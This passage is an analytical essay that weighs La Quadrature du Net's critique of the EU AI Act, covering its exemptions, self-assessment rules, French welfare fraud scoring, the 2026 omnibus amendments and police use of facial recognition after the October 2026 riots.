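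The group said surprisingly little about migration. It did not mention that emotion recognition, which the Act bans in offices and schools, remains legal at borders as a high-risk use. A border guard may use software on an asylum seeker that an employer may not use on a job applicant, although the asylum seeker has far more to lose from a wrong result. The ban on live facial recognition also does not protect people at a border crossing, because the Act does not treat it as a publicly accessible space. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* covers migration much better, and adds that the EU's own large migration and police databases are exempt until 2030.

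### National security

La Quadrature du Net wrote that the Act leaves intelligence agencies and the military "freed from all constraints", and scientific researchers free to innovate "at will". Its claim about research was careless, because the exemption is in a different paragraph from the one it cited and does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a city that wants to try facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival must follow the Act or its special rules for testing.

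The group's paraphrase of the security exclusion left out an important word, "exclusively". Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, regardless of who does the work. A company that runs facial recognition for an intelligence agency is outside the Act, but the same product comes under it once the police use it to investigate crime. The European Commission takes its definition of national security from a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice in a case that La Quadrature du Net brought. The term covers threats capable of seriously destabilising a country's basic structures, such as terrorism.

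On the Commission's reading, the Act still covers ordinary police work, including the protection of public security, and few climate protests threaten the structure of the state. Maggiore and colleagues therefore seem to exaggerate when they warn, as others do, that police could freely target climate protests if they had national-security concerns. But if a government decides that a use concerns national security, the system appears in no register, not even the closed one, and outsiders are unlikely to learn that there is a decision to challenge.

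Some lawyers think the exclusion conflicts with EU law. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that under rulings from 2020 and 2022, private companies involved in national-security work remain subject to EU law, and a state must justify any exception. This is a serious objection to the words "regardless of the type of entity". But those rulings concerned telecommunications companies that kept customer data, and they do not necessarily require the EU's legislators to extend every new law to security work. The rulings may do more to keep companies doing such work under data protection rules than to bring them under the AI Act.

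Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer who is very critical of states' use of algorithms, replied more broadly that an exception in the Act does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. He is right about the law, and the group's article tends to blur the difference between being exempt from the Act and being lawful. The group also claimed that the Act partly weakens the EU's data protection law, but a recital in the official French text, the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), states that the Act is not meant to change how that law applies.

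Ekker's reassurance has two limits. First, Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that oversight mostly starts after someone has suffered a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Second, under the Act's first recital, countries may not impose their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. The Act does allow stricter national rules on facial recognition, and a later recital leaves room for laws with other legitimate aims. Still, a parliament that wanted to ban some other high-risk system outright could expect a dispute over whether it had the power to do so. The group had always said that this was a market law, and could have quoted the first recital in support.

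### Companies that check themselves

According to La Quadrature du Net, Article 43 lets companies decide how risky their own products are. The group says that a product escapes all regulation if the company decides it is not risky, and that otherwise a private certification body must approve it. This description treats two separate steps as one and gets part of each wrong.

The first step is classification under Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list normally counts as high-risk, but its maker can conclude that it poses no significant risk because it only does a narrow procedural task, improves on finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The group rightly called these terms broad. The European Parliament's legal service shared this concern. In a working document, which Maggiore and colleagues obtained, it wrote that the rule left "a high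 level of subjectivity" to companies.

But the group omitted that a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, which prevents many of the systems that worried the group from avoiding the high-risk rules. A company that uses the filter must still document its reasons and register the product. But police and border systems are registered in the closed section of the database, where campaigners cannot check the company's reasons.

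The second step is the conformity assessment, where the law is weaker than the group said. For most systems on the list, including those for welfare, employment and predictive policing, the maker checks its own product and declares that it complies, without needing outside approval. Outside certification applies mainly to biometric systems, and even their makers can avoid it if they follow official technical standards in full. When the customer is a police or immigration authority, a public regulator does the certification instead of a private body.

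Those standards come from private organisations, CEN and CENELEC at European level and AFNOR in France, and the group expected industry to have complete latitude within them. That slightly overstates industry's freedom, since the Commission requests the standards and can write its own specifications if they fall short. But a phrase such as "appropriate" human oversight means very little until someone defines it, and companies, unlike most associations, can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings.

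The group inferred that it hardly mattered whether the CNIL or another French regulator enforced the Act, but it seems more likely that the choice does matter. If makers approve their own products, a regulator's later inspection is often the only outside check, so it matters a great deal whether the inspectors know about fundamental rights.

### The family-benefit scores

France's family-benefit offices, the *caisses d'allocations familiales*, use an algorithm to give recipients a risk score, which they use to help decide whom to inspect. La Quadrature du Net had been documenting the system for months. It argued that the ban on social scoring would not cover the algorithm, because the ban applies only to centralised systems that combine data from different parts of life, such as work, school and the police.

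Article 5(1)(c) bans a score that leads to worse treatment if the data come from an unrelated social context, or if the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour. The group discussed only the first of these situations. The ban applies even without a central system.

The European Commission has since given an example that closely resembles the French case. A welfare agency that estimates how likely recipients of household allowances are to commit fraud breaks the ban if it relies on facts with no apparent link to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or whether the family has an internet connection. A footnote to the example cites a comparison of Dutch, French and German systems and ends with a fragment naming CNAF, the national fund that runs the French scheme. The Commission also says that singling people out for extra inspections can by itself count as unfavourable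 treatment, so the fund could not defend itself by saying that a score only triggers a check.

The French scores may still be legal. The Commission adds that an agency may assess the risk of fraud using lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. Income, rent and family circumstances determine what a household is entitled to, so the fund can argue that they are relevant, even if using them leads to more inspections of poorer and less stable households. The group's prediction that such scoring would "continue unabated" may therefore prove right for a system built on this kind of data. Challengers would do better to argue that the inspections are unjustified or disproportionate, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how far that argument goes.

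## The group's verdict on advocacy and what it did next

La Quadrature du Net ended its May 2024 article by judging both the campaign and the law. It wrote that little or nothing remained of the early promises and that the AI Act would be "of no use in curbing the current drift". Opponents of AI would therefore have to consider "other means of struggle", which the group did not specify.

The group partly blamed national governments, above all the French, for blocking the bans that Parliament wanted. It also blamed the law's purpose, which it saw as creating a market for AI at a time when people were increasingly arguing about AI's effects on work, the environment and fundamental rights. The group thought rules would make the technology socially acceptable, so that companies and governments could deploy more of it. If the group is right, better amendments could have tightened parts of the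 Act but could not have turned it into a law against the spread of AI.

These explanations call for different remedies. If governments defeated the bans, campaigners should press governments harder next time, but if the purpose of the law was the problem, they were wasting their effort from the start. On police surveillance, the political explanation fits the record better. Parliament's June 2023 position kept the law's basis in market regulation and its sorting of systems by risk, yet it would still have banned live facial recognition and most predictive policing. The Act lacks those bans because the member states refused them.

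The argument about purpose works better for AI in general, since none of the three institutions ever proposed a law meant to reduce its use. Campaigners who wanted less AI in job centres and schools therefore had no provision to amend. The first recital of the law amending the Act, European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (2026), lists promoting the adoption of AI among the Act's aims, alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

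The group was especially scathing about the Act's environmental provisions. The recitals express the hope that companies will develop AI sustainably, but the rules mostly require companies to provide information. Developers of large generative models, for instance, must document their energy use. La Quadrature du Net expected these provisions to have "perfectly cosmetic effects". Documentation alone will not save electricity, though any future limit on consumption would depend on those figures.

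### How allies and the negotiators judged the Act

AlgorithmWatch had campaigned for many of the same demands, and it thought that advocacy had achieved something. In a press release just after the political agreement of December 2023, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal*, it listed these gains over the Commission's draft, and credited the first two to "intense advocacy efforts":

- Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights.
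- They also have duties of public transparency.
- People whom a high-risk system affects can complain and ask for an explanation.
- The list of bans is considerably longer.
- Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have binding duties, which include reporting on energy efficiency.

AlgorithmWatch also named several of the loopholes that La Quadrature du Net criticised five months later, including the exceptions for the police and national security and companies' say in whether their own products count as high-risk. It called the Act "just one puzzle piece among many". The two organisations disagreed less about the contents of the law than about what to compare it with. AlgorithmWatch compared it with the Commission's draft, and much of what Parliament added improved on that draft. La Quadrature du Net compared it with what French police and welfare offices were already doing,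 very little of which the Act clearly stops.

AlgorithmWatch also judged the deal before its final wording existed, and warned that nobody could tell how much the bans would protect people until the text was finished. One of the bans it welcomed, on biometric categorisation, ended up with an exception for law enforcement that lawyers still interpret differently.

Amnesty International was closer to La Quadrature du Net in tone. In *EU*, a statement on Parliament's March 2024 vote, Amnesty adviser Mher Hakobyan called the Act a milestone but said that the EU had put the interests of industry and the police before people's rights. Hakobyan concluded that governments elsewhere should learn from the EU's failure and write stronger, binding laws, whereas La Quadrature du Net, with similar complaints, had concluded that its side needed something other than legislation.

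As early as 2021, EDRi, which led the coalition that Amnesty belonged to, had seen the principle that some uses of AI are too harmful to allow as another kind of gain. La Quadrature du Net gave this principle no weight in its verdict. The weight it deserves depends on whether legislators extend the list of bans, which they did in 2026.

Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were far more positive than any of the campaigners. According to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, they celebrated the March vote as a major achievement and wanted to promote the EU's approach globally. Politicians rarely criticise a law they have spent years negotiating. But Benifei had opposed the governments' demands on policing and lost on most of them, so he evidently thought the rest of the law was worth having.

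### Data centres, Hiatus and the Paris summit

On the day of that vote, President Macron received a report from France's AI commission on how to strengthen the country's position. According to Roccia's summary, its 25 recommendations included a €10 billion fund, more computing power, faster answers from the CNIL and fewer authorisation requirements for health data. La Quadrature du Net saw the same strategy in a bill on the "simplification of economic life", which it could oppose in France.

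The group said the bill would speed up the construction of data centres by sidestepping local challenges, and that Microsoft would be one of the main beneficiaries. In February 2025, while the National Assembly was debating the bill, the group added in *AI Action Summit* that it would circumvent local planning and environmental protections. The group also accused the government of keeping the National Commission for Public Debate, which organises consultations on large projects, out of a growing number of industrial schemes.

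Data centres make a better target for protest than an EU regulation because each one has a site, neighbours and a planning file. People who have never heard of Article 5 may well come to a meeting about their electricity supply. The group's example was Marseille, where it says the growth of data centres delayed the electrification of the docks, so cruise ships go on polluting the Saint-Antoine district. But such campaigns do little about the surveillance that first worried the group, because police in a town that keeps data centres out can still run software on computers elsewhere.

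To bring these causes together, the group initiated Hiatus, a coalition of French organisations launched just before the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Most of the 22 first signatories of its manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, came from outside digital rights. They included the presidents of the Human Rights League, a magistrates' union and a lawyers' union, and the general secretary of the teachers' union SNES-FSU. The director of the farming cooperative L'Atelier Paysan also signed, as did members of environmental groups and of campaigns against microchip factories and data centres.

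The signatories objected to AI as an industry. They wrote about mining, water and energy, the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, and the loss of skills in occupations from farming to the arts. They thought the AI Act mainly promoted a booming market. They left open whether some uses might serve the public, but demanded democratic control over the technology and "a drastic limitation of its uses".

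The demand for a "drastic limitation" is broad enough for teachers, farmers and judges to agree on, but it is also vague. The letters of 2023 had named practices for the law to ban, which a legislator could have turned into amendments. Nobody can write amendments from the new demand until the coalition says which uses it wants to end. La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* promised joint actions to translate the manifesto into policy, so the group had not given up on changing the law.

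The manifesto's argument about competition is weaker. Its signatories called it absurd to pour public money into AI, since Europe will probably never catch up with the United States and China. That may be a reason not to subsidise European AI companies, but it doesn't justify using less AI, because French schools and offices can buy American products.

At the summit, Macron said France wanted to accelerate. La Quadrature du Net contrasted the €109 billion of private investment under discussion, €50 billion of it from the United Arab Emirates for a giant data centre, with the austerity budget the French parliament had just passed. It warned that Europe's rush into AI could lead to "a kind of techno-fascism", but its article does little to explain how. The group also wrote that Macron and Ursula von der Leyen seemed determined to trim the few principles in the AI Act. That claim has better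 support, as the Commission proposed the AI omnibus later that year.

### The AI omnibus and the letter to safeguard the Act

Parliament adopted the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament's summary, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), shows that the main effect is delay. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include most police uses, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI used as a safety component in products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

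The omnibus also reduces some of companies' duties. The original Act required them to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must support staff in learning about it. They also have less information to enter in the EU database.

The official reasons for the delay partly support the group's complaint about private standards bodies. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that the technical standards were late, as were the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. La Quadrature du Net had worried that industry would write weak standards, but its 2024 article did not consider that missing standards could postpone the duties, leaving people with even less protection in the meantime.

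But the omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell a system meant for this, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate measures to prevent it. Campaigners who valued the principle of banning some uses can point to this, because legislators extended the list only two years after adopting it. However, the ban is aimed at "undressing" apps, which no government was asking to keep for its police, so it is weak evidence that campaigners could win a ban on police surveillance in the same way.

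Before the vote, La Quadrature du Net had signed a letter defending the law it had condemned. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, subtitled "Safeguard the AI Act", has 40 signatories, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. The letter is undated, but the signatories cite documents from March 2026 and call the trilogues imminent, so they must have written it between March and the June vote.

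They asked the EU to reject the omnibus. They argued that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately, and that the changes would delay people's protection from high-risk systems such as biometric identification. They also defended Article 49(2), which requires a company that decides its product is not high-risk to register it anyway. The Commission wanted to delete this duty, while Parliament and the Council wanted to keep it without making companies enter their reasons.

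The letter does not explain why a group that had called the Act useless now defended its "core safeguards". The two positions are partly compatible, since people can think a law far too weak and still object to weakening it further. Article 49(2) also concerns the self-classification that the group had attacked in 2024. Without a register, hardly anyone outside a company would learn that it had exempted its own product. Still, the letter makes sense only if some of the Act's duties are worth having, and the group's 2024 verdict had come close to denying that. In practice, the group had added coalitions and local campaigns to its work while continuing to sign letters to Brussels.

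### Facial recognition after the riots of October 2026

On the weekend of 17 October 2026, protests over the cost of living turned into rioting and looting across France. LCP's *Les violences du 17 octobre s'invitent dans une audition de Gérald Darmanin* (2026) reports that the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, told deputies that police had taken 2,513 people into custody by Monday evening. Darmanin also said that investigators would use facial recognition to compare pictures from social media with the police's file of mugshots.

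Accounts differ on whom the police were looking for. *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, presents the technology as a way to find looters and rioters, while La Quadrature du Net wrote that the minister wanted to identify participants in the social movement. The difference matters because searching for every face in a march, unlike searching for someone filmed emptying a shop, includes people who aren't suspected of a crime. The officers AFP watched were investigating particular crimes, which supports the narrower description, but they were using ordinary camera footage.

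The government claims that the rules of the TAJ, the police's criminal-records file, provide a legal basis for such searches. Earlier in the year, when asked about facial recognition on officers' phones, the interior ministry had said that these rules authorise it when it is not in real time, as reported in La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026). La Quadrature du Net considers this basis highly questionable, and points out in *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) that the file can include people who merely passed through a police station and were never prosecuted. A search can therefore name someone with no conviction and miss a looter whom the police have never recorded.

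The AI Act does very little to restrict these searches, because they are not live and are used to identify an unknown suspect, which needs no court approval. The omnibus has postponed the rules for recordings, but that probably made no difference here, since Article 111 of the Act already gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The Act bans police from building a face database by scraping social media indiscriminately, but they don't need such a database to compare selected images with mugshots.

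Police have also used the file during street checks. The investigative outlet Disclose revealed that officers can photograph people with their work phones and search for their faces in the TAJ. An 18-year-old stopped in Marseille in April 2025 said that police identified him this way without asking for his papers. Such searches seem to count as real-time facial recognition. Ariane Lavrilleux, the journalist behind the investigation, told La Brèche that the interior minister had pretended to be surprised and restated that using facial recognition is illegal, and that the CNIL had begun checks. Facial recognition searches of the file rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024.

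Investigations like this may be the most effective of the "other means". Disclose had earlier revealed that police had illegally used the Israeli software BriefCam for eight years, and the authorities then uninstalled it. Exposure worked because the law already prohibited this use, so the method still depends on good laws.

It may be less effective against newer tools. *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs* (Filankembo, 2026) reports that police searched for looters with software called Système V, which can pick out a person in thousands of hours of video from a short written prompt. If the software works from clothing rather than faces, the AI Act's rules on biometric identification may not cover it.

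La Quadrature du Net's latest statement, *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), appeared on 2 November and reprints part of a March brochure on what the police may do in identity checks. The group demands an outright ban on facial recognition, rather than a better legal framework or better software, and opposes even its technical and commercial development. It also dismisses uses such as unlocking a phone with one's face as unnecessary.

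Its case is largely historical. In 1883 Alphonse Bertillon, who worked for the Paris police, proposed identifying suspects by measuring their bodies. From 1912 the French state made people without a fixed home carry a booklet of such measurements, and the Vichy government later imposed identity cards on all citizens. The group argues that facial recognition would go further because the authorities could identify people by their faces without their knowledge, which would amount to a permanent identity check.

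This history is a good reason to distrust promises that the police will use a tool only on a few suspects. It gives less support to the claim that no safeguard could ever be enough, since identity cards share the same history and few people now want to abolish them. Only legislators can pass the ban the group demands, so it still needs the kind of advocacy it had lost faith in two years earlier.
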